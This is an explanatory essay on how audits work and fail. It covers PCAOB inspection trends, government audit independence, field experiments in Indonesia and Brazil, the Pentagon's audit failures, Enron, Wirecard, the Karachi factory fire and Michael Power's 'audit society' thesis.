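| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

### Better audits or softer inspections

The firms say their audits got better. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte mentions its use of AI. The timing gives them some support, since the rates were already falling under Erica Williams, the PCAOB chair whose board published the 2024 results along with a staff study of the improvement. The two smaller firms also improved, but the PCAOB still faulted a third of their audits, which would be odd if it were being lenient with every firm.

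The inspections may instead have become softer. Williams was forced out in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) announced a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019, and three other new members. It also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that regulators must avoid placing excessive burdens on businesses and that the smaller budget did not make the PCAOB's mission less important.

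Enforcement fell too. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its penalties dropped by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board had finalised most of those cases before Williams left. In *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (2026), the economic consultancy Brattle predicted a further substantial drop.

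However, enforcement figures are weak evidence of how strictly inspectors read files, and some enforcement work may be moving to the SEC. Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team* reports that the SEC has been recruiting for its own team to pursue auditors. In August 2026 the SEC also set up a unit for financial reporting fraud (Erroll and Baker, 2026, *SEC Enforcement Launches New Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit*).

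*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, makes the most detailed case for suspicion. Its writer calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and that the odds of so large a drop happening by chance were 1 in 14,000. This almost rules out chance, but it doesn't favor either reading, since both predict a real drop. The calculation also can't account for a change in how inspectors chose the audits.

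The dates of the reports are more suggestive. In 2025 all four Big Four reports were dated the same day in February. In 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated in May, PwC's in June and EY's in late July. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The writer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits this is speculation about a confidential process. Even if some did, the staff may have been wrong about those findings.

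The drafts could settle much of this. If they listed many more deficiencies than the published reports, the board or the SEC removed some, and someone could then ask why. The law keeps the drafts from the public, but the PCAOB allows audit firms to discuss inspection findings with their clients' audit committees. Any large company's committee could therefore ask to see what changed. The writer thinks Congress could probably obtain the drafts too. The post also suggests asking whether former Big Four staff recused themselves from reports on their old firms.

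Even if the drafts matched the final reports, inspectors could still have been softer earlier in the process, by choosing easier audits or spending fewer hours on each. The PCAOB could publish how it selected audits in 2024 and 2025. A slower test would be to count later corrections to company accounts, which should be fewer for those years if audits really improved. A better test would be a check like Gujarat's, in which experienced inspectors grade a random mix of files from 2023 and 2025 by the same criteria, without knowing the original findings.

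The improvement up to 2024 is probably real, because a demanding board recorded it. The further fall to 8% is harder to trust without the drafts.

### The changes of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the PCAOB announced that it had reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026). Judging by their names, one will handle firms in the global networks, another unaffiliated firms and a third international cases. The other two are called Strategic Risk and Super Intelligence. Specialists may build better cases, but the number of cases will depend more on staff and on what the board is willing to pursue.

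The changes to quality control may matter more. In 2024 the SEC approved QC 1000, a PCAOB standard that required each audit firm to identify the risks to its own work, design procedures against them, and evaluate the results every year in a report to the PCAOB. The standard also required firms that audit more than 100 listed companies to appoint at least one outside person able to exercise independent judgement about the system. It was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping the requirement for an outside expert, as Corso (2026) reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. On 2 November the SEC approved the board's recommended amendments to QC 1000.

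Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. One good reason to do this is that a fault in a firm's training or software can affect every audit it does, while inspectors read 64 files at each Big Four firm in 2025. But a system can look excellent on paper and still fail. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, caps on their workload and a three-year limit, and it took a second set of measurements to show that their figures were false. If inspectors open fewer files, outsiders will also find it harder to compare future deficiency rates with the 26%, 20% and 8% of the past three years.

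## Auditing governments and acting on the findings

Gujarat's pollution board could assign auditors to factories because it had power over them. Nobody has that kind of power over a national government, so one of the state's own institutions has to audit it. The government usually proposes this auditor's budget and the laws it works under, and the auditor's findings may embarrass ministers.

INTOSAI, the international body of supreme audit institutions, agreed on a set of protections for public auditors in Lima in 1977 and a more precise set in Mexico in 2007. Its *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013) contains both texts and a 2011 United Nations resolution encouraging member states to apply them.

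### Protecting the auditor from the government

| Protection | What the declarations ask for | What a government could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A process that keeps the auditor independent of the executive | Choose a friend |
| Tenure | A long fixed term, set rules for removal, and immunity for official acts | Dismiss or prosecute the author of a harsh report |
| Budget | Money the executive does not control, and a right to appeal to the legislature for more | Cut the staff until the audits stop |
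| Access | All the necessary records, on time | Withhold files or send them late |
| Publication | At least one report a year, with the auditor free to decide its content | Keep a report in a drawer until after an election |
| Follow-up | A system for checking what audited bodies do about recommendations | Thank the auditor and do nothing |

The head of the UK's National Audit Office serves a ten-year term and can be removed early only if both Houses of Parliament request the removal. The head of its American counterpart, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), serves for 15 years, and only Congress can start the removal process. Neither can serve a second term, which takes away one reason to please the government.

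The declarations also limit what auditors do. They normally examine how officials carry out a policy and leave the policy itself to politicians. An auditor can report that a new prison cost twice its budget, but not that the country locks up too many people. This limit helps keep auditors out of party politics, although an auditor who finds that a programme has achieved nothing comes close to telling ministers to end it.

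The Lima Declaration acknowledges that no state institution can be absolutely independent of the state it belongs to. The preamble to INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) also acknowledges that no audit institution currently meets all of the declaration's provisions.

In Britain, Parliament presses the government to act on audit findings. The Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons takes up many of the National Audit Office's reports, questions the audited department's most senior civil servant in public, and then publishes recommendations. The government normally replies within two months, saying which recommendations it accepts and giving a date for finishing each, which makes them harder for officials to forget. Later progress reports list the commitments that are still open.

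Some recommendations take a decade to show their full value. Khan (2026), in *DOD Financial Management*, gives an example from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. After auditing its accounts for 2012, GAO recommended that it finish automating updates to its files when taxpayers died. The service did so in 2013. By October 2024 it had locked the accounts of about 57 million dead taxpayers, which stops anyone from using their details to file a fraudulent return.

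### An experiment on village roads

Audit reports alone cannot show whether audits reduce theft, because a more thorough auditor will find more of it. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) therefore measured theft separately from the audits, in a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget, and an elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers.

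The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. Olken chose 283 of the villages at random, by subdistrict. Officials there learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their project and present its findings at a public meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual chance of an audit.

When the roads were finished, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each one to measure the layers. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some sand always blows off the truck, he also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

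In villages with the usual risk of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. If audits had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the analysis includes the culverts and retaining walls that went with the roads, and weaker in one version that put the fall at only 4.8 percentage points. Olken's preferred estimate is a fall of about eight percentage points.

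Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and others only after Olken's engineers had taken their measurements, but he found no significant difference between the two groups.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without proper bids. Such findings could make a public meeting uncomfortable but were not enough to convict anyone, so a penalty was unlikely even when an audit was certain. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending in their villages to about 6%.

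The auditors checked the receipts and the road but not who got the jobs, and some officials seem to have benefited by hiring relatives instead. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay than in other villages, and relatives of village officials about 8 points more likely. Overall, about 30% of households had someone working on the road. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, though officials under scrutiny may have wanted workers they trusted.

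Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Each local team had to account for the money at three public meetings, but few ordinary people came, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation. In about two-thirds of the villages, he had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting, and half of those villages also received anonymous comment forms. Invitations alone raised the number of ordinary villagers at a typical meeting from 16 to 29. Yet missing spending fell by only about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

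The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, apparently because workers came to claim their own pay. Nobody had the same personal reason to count truckloads of rock, and materials made up most of the cost. The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out. Where neighbourhood heads distributed them, the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing.

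Each audit cost about $500, including the villagers' time and the economic cost of the taxes that paid for it. Olken estimates a net gain of $245 per village, counting the $468 that officials no longer stole as a loss to them. Excluding that loss raises the gain to about $713. Both figures depend on an assumption about how much longer a road lasts when none of its rock is missing. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, the audit agency was often considered corrupt, so countries may benefit from more audits even if their auditors are not entirely honest.

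### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities at random in 2003. Officials draw the names in public, alongside the national lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two in each place, examining accounts and inspecting federally funded building works and public services. The comptroller's office publishes the report online. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

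*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities selected for a second audit with those selected for their first. Corruption was about 8% lower where auditors had been before, but ordinary mismanagement did not fall. A past audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. Mayors apparently learned from audits of neighbouring municipalities too. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%.

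Avis and colleagues then built a model to estimate why the mayors behaved better. They attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to the legal consequences mayors expected, and much less to elections or better candidates. That percentage depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors judge their risk of another audit. The rise in legal action is more direct evidence and supports the same explanation. The researchers also checked whether mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better, and found no evidence of this.

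Voters respond to audits. In 2008 Ferraz and Finan compared Brazilian municipalities whose audit results came out before the 2004 elections with those whose results came out afterwards. Voters who had seen the results punished corrupt mayors and rewarded clean ones, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. But Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so the threat of losing re-election does not affect mayors in their second term.

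Officials in Java and Brazil feared different consequences of an audit. In Java, prosecutors rarely charged anyone in a village, and officials worried more about the next election. In Brazil, the police and the courts were a more serious threat. In both places, audits worked because officials expected someone other than the auditors to act on the findings.

### Nine failed audits at the Pentagon

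Audits have posed less of a threat to the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The department spends more than $1 trillion a year and has had to undergo a full audit every year since fiscal 2018. None of the nine audits so far has produced a clean (unqualified) opinion on its accounts as a whole.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a 1990 law makes each federal agency's inspector general responsible for auditing its accounts, with the option of hiring outside firms. On 18 December 2025 the Department of War released its audit results for fiscal 2025, which included a disclaimer for the eighth time, meaning that the auditors could not give an opinion on the accounts. The department's inspector general identified 26 material weaknesses and found that the department could not provide enough reliable evidence to support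 its figures (DoW OIG 2026). A disclaimer makes theft harder to rule out, though it does not show that anyone stole money.

Khan, a GAO director, presented the findings to a House subcommittee on 13 May 2026. He testified that the Defense Department was the only one of the 24 agencies under the 1990 law that had never received a clean opinion. Its auditors record each defect in a notice with a recommendation, and they can check in later years whether the department has fixed it. They issued 2,595 of these notices in 2018 alone. Some offices have resolved many of theirs. In fiscal 2025, for example, the Army closed 23 of the 24 findings behind one weakness in its accounting for environmental clean-up and disposal. But across the department, Khan saw only limited progress on material weaknesses since 2021.

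He also had doubts about the department's new plan. Congress has set a deadline of 31 December 2028 for a clean opinion. To meet it, the department will concentrate on finding evidence for its largest figures, mostly by testing big samples by hand, and will not give priority to repairing key internal controls for at least two years. The oven maker's auditor could similarly test more invoices when the supervisor's checks failed, but that did not make the supervisor start checking them. The department might get its clean opinion in 2028 and then have to repeat the whole effort in 2029.

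The Pentagon failed its ninth consecutive audit, according to results released on 16 November 2026. Jules Hurst, the department's finance chief, said that 14 of its 25 separately audited parts had passed, up from 11 the year before, and that they held 56% of its assets, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays a report by the trade site Breaking Defense, counts only 12 and says the department expects four more by February 2027, which would bring the share of assets to 56%. Hurst's count may therefore include opinions that the auditors have not yet issued. The department also plans to merge the 25 opinions into eight, which should save work but will make it harder for outsiders to see which part failed.

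The Defense Department has faced few consequences for failing its audits. After eight disclaimers, the president requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 44% more than the year before. Congress will not shut down the armed forces over missing records, so it would need a smaller penalty that it might impose. Senators from both parties have proposed that any part of the department that fails its audit return 1% of its budget.

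The audits have still had some benefits, which Khan says include savings, better systems and a clearer picture of what the department owns. The Marine Corps has received a clean opinion every year since fiscal 2023, which suggests that the armed services can pass. But the department holds about 82% of the federal government's physical assets, and its poor accounts are one of three main reasons GAO cannot give an opinion on the accounts of the US government as a whole.

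### English councils without audit opinions

The UK's national accounts have a similar gap, but it comes from local government. In November 2024 the head of the National Audit Office declined for the first time to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole British public sector, largely because so many English councils had no audited figures to contribute.

In September 2023 English local bodies had 918 overdue audits. Low fees were one cause of the backlog. Another was the government's closure of the Audit Commission, the public body that supervised council audits, in 2015, which left nobody in overall charge. After several corporate scandals, regulators also pressed audit firms to check property values more closely, so auditors spent long hours checking the value of buildings that councils did not intend to sell.

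Ministers set deadlines to clear the backlog. Auditors had until 13 December 2024 to give an opinion on all accounts up to 2022–23, whether or not they had finished the work. They issued disclaimers on hundreds of sets of accounts that they had not finished auditing. There was a case for this, since an audit of four-year-old figures is not much help to a councillor setting next year's budget. But many of the accounts left the backlog without a proper check.

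A disclaimer also makes the next audit harder. An auditor cannot confirm how much a council's reserves changed during the year if nobody confirmed the opening balance, so many councils have received disclaimers for later years too. Auditors will need several years to rebuild the missing evidence. The deadline for the 2024–25 accounts was 27 February 2026, and the deadline for 2025–26 is 31 January 2027. In July 2025 the government introduced a bill to create a Local Audit Office that would oversee the local audit system.

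Residents may find it hard to tell what a disclaimer means. The auditor has to explain the reason for it, but few people read that far, so a council with bad books can be mistaken for one whose auditor ran out of time.

### Dismissing the inspectors general

The inspector general who audits the Pentagon works inside the department, so the Lima Declaration would class these audits as internal. Congress created most federal inspectors general from 1978 onwards and gave them some protection against removal. A president may remove one, but must notify Congress 30 days beforehand and, since 2022, give detailed, case-specific reasons.

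On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email with immediate effect, citing only changing priorities. One of them, Robert Storch, was responsible for the Defense Department's audits. He and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, because he could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

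The law guaranteed the inspectors general little beyond a month's warning, and they did not get it. Congress could try to give them fixed terms and allow removal only for misconduct or neglect. But the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect executive officials from dismissal, so courts might strike down such a law.

The offices continued under other leaders, and that December Storch's old office again declined to give an opinion on the department's accounts. This is some evidence that the dismissals did not soften the audits. However, an inspector general has wide discretion over what else to investigate, and nobody can count the investigations that a successor avoids for fear of dismissal.

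A government can also pressure auditors through their budget. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that the inspectors general share, and oversight.gov, the website where they publish their reports, went offline for a time. The inspectors general could still write reports, but the public lost the easiest way to find them.

### Secret spending

In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general released an audit of how the department supervises the contractors who maintain its F-35 fighters. Three days later the office listed another audit, on how cyber defence teams report their readiness, but published only the title and a note that the report is classified and has no redacted version. A reader can file a freedom-of-information request, but cannot tell from the listing whether the auditors found the teams ready.

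According to the Lima declaration, all public financial operations should be subject to audit, whether or not they appear in the national budget. Auditors may leave protected matters out of the published report, but only after weighing secrecy against the benefits of disclosure. A spy agency should therefore be subject to audit even when it has good reasons to limit who reads the results.

Someone with a security clearance has to read classified material on the public's behalf. The main readers outside the executive are the intelligence committees of Congress in the United States and the members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee in Britain. The public can see very little of this material. Since 2018, American accounting rules have let agencies modify their published accounts to protect classified activities. Agencies print a general notice that the rules allow such changes,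 so readers cannot tell which agencies have made them.

Overseers with security clearance also rely on the agency for their evidence. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, its staff read the records on a computer network that the CIA had set up. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed the part of the network reserved for the Senate staff, and the CIA's director apologised. That December, after months of argument over what to black out, the committee published about 500 pages of its report, which was more than 6,700 pages long.

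Outsiders cannot check what such a committee concludes in private, but they can at least ask whether it is free to announce that an agency has refused it a document. The announcement need not reveal the secret, and voters and other legislators could then demand an explanation.

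## How audits fail while appearing to work

When the Pentagon's auditors decline to give an opinion, everyone knows that the accounts have not passed. An undeserved pass is more dangerous, because people rely on it when they lend money or go to work. Enron, the German company Wirecard and a garment factory in Karachi had all passed their most recent completed audits before the two companies collapsed and the factory burned.

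### Enron and the 3% rule

Enron kept much of its debt out of its accounts by placing it in special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a particular deal. American rules at the time let Enron leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled it and had put in at-risk equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. An entity with $400 million of assets needed only $12 million from outside investors.

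In 1997 Enron created an entity called Chewco to buy a partner's share of an investment fund for $383 million. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity, and nearly all of what it raised came from Barclays, a British bank. But Barclays wanted $6.6 million in cash as security, and the fund supplied it. More than half of the supposed equity was therefore not at risk, so Chewco did not meet the requirement. When Enron included Chewco and the fund in its accounts in November 2001, it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by about $400 million in total and raised its reported debt for each of those years by more than $500 million.

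Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had the papers that Enron chose to show it. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had concealed the cash security. But Barclays knew about the cash, and Andersen could have asked Enron for permission to write to the bank, much as the oven maker's auditor writes to customers. A committee of Enron's board later concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties.

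Andersen knew that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with Enron, so he could gain personally when Enron got a bad deal. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed this conflict of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron as a client. In 2000 Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. It had also charged for advice on some of the entities it audited.

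The warnings about Enron came from people other than its auditor, Andersen. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, began betting against the company in late 2000, and a reporter at *Fortune* asked in March 2001 how it made its money. In August Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president who had once worked for Andersen, warned the chairman that accounting scandals could bring the company down. Newspaper stories about Fastow's partnerships and an SEC inquiry followed in October. By the time Enron filed for bankruptcy in December, Andersen's staff had shredded many of their files.

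### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a card-payment processor, joined the DAX in 2018, when the index comprised Germany's thirty leading listed companies. It attributed much of its profit to partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, and claimed that trustees held the proceeds for it in bank accounts. By the end of 2019 those accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's assets, but the money did not exist.

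EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years. The *Financial Times* later found that, for 2016 to 2018, EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard instead of getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank where the cash was supposed to be. The fraud was elaborate, as EY said, but writing to the bank is one of the first things a trainee auditor learns to do. A letter from a trustee is a much weaker substitute when the company chose that trustee.

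Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, passed documents to the *Financial Times*, which began reporting on suspected forgery there in January 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by banning short sales of Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Further articles that October led Wirecard's supervisory board to hire a second audit firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that most of the partner business was real.

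By then Wirecard was claiming that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June, once someone had checked with them directly, both banks told EY that the documents were false. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest.

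### The certificate in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi whose main customer was KiK, a German discount chain. About three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private labour standard covering health and safety, child labour and working hours. RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the certificate based on visits by a local subcontractor.

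A Pakistani court found in 2020 that extortionists had started the fire, and it sentenced two men to death. But many of the workers died because barred windows and locked or blocked exits kept them from getting out. The owners had also added a wooden mezzanine to the building without permission.

The inspectors relied on the factory's own records, a tour, and interviews with workers. Some workers later said that managers had coached them on what to tell inspectors. RINA maintained that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit. That may be true of the doors, which managers could have unlocked for the day, but a mezzanine would have been hard to hide. Nobody seems to have asked the city for the approved building plans, or returned unannounced at the end of a shift to try the exits.

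At Enron and Wirecard, insiders and journalists exposed the truth. In Karachi the fire did.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Disasters that come to light cannot show how many similar frauds never do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, found a way to estimate the number by using Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. They start from a simple identity:

share of companies committing fraud = share whose fraud comes to light ÷ chance that a fraud comes to light

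The chance that a fraud will be detected is harder to estimate than the number of frauds that come to light. To estimate it, the researchers needed a group of companies where fraud had suddenly become much harder to hide. They used Andersen's former clients, which made up about a fifth of large American listed companies. These companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine them closely, while journalists and short sellers were looking for another fraud like Enron's.

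Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 companies are caught committing fraud in ordinary conditions, compared with 60 in every 1,000 of Andersen's former clients, which faced extra scrutiny. If both groups were equally dishonest and the scrutiny exposed every fraud, the true rate of fraud is 6% and ordinary conditions reveal only a third of it. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true rate is higher and the ordinary chance of detection is lower, so 6% is a lower limit on fraud and one third is an upper limit on detection. The count includes only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when no company could have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny.

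The 2014 draft of "How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light in normal times and that one large company in seven was engaged in fraud. A later version raised the estimated detection rate to one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%, and lowered the share of companies engaged in fraud to one in ten in an average year between the late 1990s and 2004. The detection rate also depends on what counts as fraud, ranging from 29% for frauds that auditors helped to expose to 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement over accounting.

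The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which may seem odd because Enron was one of them. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Four measures count only detected misconduct, so a lenient auditor could have made its clients look clean. The other four are warning scores calculated from companies' published figures. These scores don't depend on detection, but a high score is only a reason for suspicion.

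The method also counts allegations as frauds. Companies settled most of the lawsuits in the data out of court, and nobody proved intent. If lawyers were quicker to sue former Andersen clients than other companies on the same facts, the extra lawsuits would inflate the estimate of hidden fraud. The finding that a lot of fraud goes undetected seems fairly safe, but the figure of one company in ten is much less certain, and it describes a period that ended more than twenty years ago.

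In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended less on investors, the SEC and auditors than on employees, journalists and industry regulators. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to inside information or could expect a financial reward.

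### Tips and external audits

Tips exposed 43% of the 2,402 workplace fraud cases in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, and 55% of those tips came from employees. Internal audits found 15% of the cases, management reviews found 13%, and external audits found only about 2%.

That last figure is somewhat unfair to external auditors, though their critics like to quote it. The median loss was $104,000, and an error of that size would not be material in the accounts of most large companies. Fraud in the financial statements, which external auditors are mainly there to catch, featured in only 6% of cases. Most of the others involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's property. The median loss in cases found by external auditors was more than twice that in cases found through tips.

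The sample also contains only discovered frauds. ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), the web page that accompanies the study, explains that each examiner described the largest case he or she had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The figures therefore show how known frauds came to light, but undiscovered frauds may be of a kind that neither tips nor audits reach. The survey also cannot count frauds that never happened because a bookkeeper expected an audit.

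Concealment helps explain why auditors miss fraud. The culprit had created false paper documents in 39% of the cases, and only 11% involved no attempt at concealment.

### The audit society

In a 1994 paper and a 1997 book, both called *The Audit Society*, Michael Power argued that audits can fail even when the documents are genuine, the auditors are diligent, and everyone follows the procedure.

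Power's account begins with British public services in the 1980s. Ministers gave hospitals, schools and agencies more control over their own budgets but still wanted to direct them from the centre. Audit seemed to allow both. It had the prestige of financial auditing, and Power thought the idea of audit spread much faster than any clear notion of what auditors of medicine or teaching would do.

An auditor can only check work that leaves traces. A nurse who spends twenty minutes calming a frightened patient has nothing to show for it unless she also fills in a form, and if she is short of time, she may spend less of it with the patient to get the form done. Organisations likewise change how they work, creating targets, procedures and files that an auditor can follow. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that this preparation for inspection is what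 drives the audit society.

Watching the work itself is slow and needs expertise, so auditors increasingly check the organisation's own system for controlling it. In a hospital, they may ask whether doctors have a procedure for reviewing deaths and whether someone signed the minutes. Michael Power called this "the control of control". A hospital that keeps good minutes can pass such an audit even if its doctors are poor.

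According to Power, audits ultimately produce comfort. Few outsiders can tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, so either kind reassures them. Auditors can charge fees that match the public's high expectations, and regulators can appear to be in control. When an audit fails conspicuously, people usually demand more auditing. Power expected that either the audit would become a ritual that staff keep separate from their real work, or its demands would take over that work.

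Ali Enterprises fits this description well. The factory gained a certificate that could reassure foreign customers, and the certifier gained a fee, whether or not anyone had checked that the doors opened. Wirecard fits less well, because EY's failure was to omit an ordinary financial check. A more thorough traditional audit would probably have caught the fraud years earlier.

### Replies and second thoughts

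Power's critics complain that he made his thesis too easy to confirm. In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby (2007) objects that he declined to define audit, so anything called an audit could serve as evidence. Her examples are a personal trainer's audit of his client's muscles and a project in which Scottish schoolchildren audited their snacks.

Maltby also thinks Power left some people out. Employees and creditors of a failing company would benefit from an audit that worked, and many of them know it, but in Power's account the public can only feel anxious and ask for more of the same empty audits. Charities and trade unions have campaigned for factory audits, which companies have resisted. Even an audit that a company pays for can produce unwelcome results. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit for Nike revealed serious dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam.

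She objects on historical grounds to Power's view that the demand for an audit is a sign that trust has broken down. In the nineteenth century, shareholders in the cotton companies of Oldham, near Manchester, used amateur auditors from among themselves, and local newspapers printed the audited accounts. The richer investors who later bought out those shareholders preferred inside information.

The most damaging criticism of Power's argument is that its evidence is selective. Power once said researchers should look for the negative consequences of audit, but anyone who looks only for those will find them, because every institution has some bad effects. Maltby cites a study of public management in eight countries in which Christopher Hood and his colleagues found that audit's role had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They suggested that Power had picked cases in which audit had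 expanded and generalised from them.

Maltby ends by calling Power's thesis a "stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable" from academics, doctors and civil servants. This may be partly true, but it doesn't answer the argument, because a doctor who resents filling in a form may still be right that the form is useless.

Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, were friendlier. They questioned how Power defined audit and whether he had confused it with performance measurement, and considered how auditing might do more good than he allowed. The distinction between audit and performance measurement matters because a school that teaches to the test may be responding to a published league table, which would exist even if no auditor ever visited.

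In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in *The Audit Society*: its focus on Britain, its tendency to use cases that fitted the argument, and its lack of a mechanism to explain why auditing persists when so many people dislike it. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) asks whether the book's argument needs adjusting now that digital systems collect so much information and the line between accounting and surveillance is blurring.

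In Power's model, auditing persists even among people who know its faults because repeated record-keeping forms habits that sustain it. These habits form around the audit trail, the linked records that connect a reported result to what people did. British universities, for example, now have to report the social and economic impact of their research. A lecturer may at first find the exercise crude, but she collects letters and dates to complete it, and the university hires staff and builds a database. After a few rounds she starts saving the evidence before anyone asks, and she and her colleagues treat the scores as facts about their work. They then approach the next reporting demand in the same way.

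The same process can do some good. Staff may find it easier to act on a value such as patient safety once they have records of it. Power cites another accounting scholar, Anthony Hopwood, who observed that the cost of patient care was only an idea among health economists until accountants made it something a hospital could work with. Power now concludes that auditing is not inherently harmful and involves a trade-off between the risks and benefits of accounting for what people value. This is considerably milder than his tone in 1994. His theory is about why people keep records, and it gives little help in predicting when those records will be true.

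### Testing the thesis

Experiments have shown that audits sometimes change how an audited body behaves, rather than just producing comfort and tidier files. Measurements from holes dug in Javanese roads showed that less money went missing when an audit was certain. A separate survey of Gujarat's factories showed that they polluted less after the reform.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Power's thesis. Gujarat's old audits produced plenty of paperwork and many false figures. In the audits that had real effects, somebody checked the smoke, the rock or the money, so his argument is strongest against audits that check only files and systems.

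The experiments provide the least evidence about the places that worried Power most. In a university course, for example, no physical measurement can show how much of the teaching is missing. Where outsiders cannot measure the work independently, they also cannot easily tell whether an audit improved the work or only the paperwork, so Power's suspicion is harder to dismiss there.

### Signs of an empty audit

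Some failing audits leave patterns that an outsider can look for, such as a cluster of results just inside a limit. Suppose a regulator receives 40 chimney readings within 10% of the legal limit, on either side. If auditors measured honestly and the plants took no special care near the limit, roughly half of these readings should be above it. If 36 are below, luck is a very poor explanation, since the probability of 36 or more heads in 40 coin tosses is about one in ten million.

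The pattern could still be innocent, because a careful manager may run a plant just under the limit on purpose. The regulator can find out by repeating some of the measurements. In Gujarat the auditors' readings clustered below the limit and the independent ones mostly did not. (Enron's entities invited a similar question. When outside equity comes to almost exactly 3%, an auditor should look closely at where it came from.)

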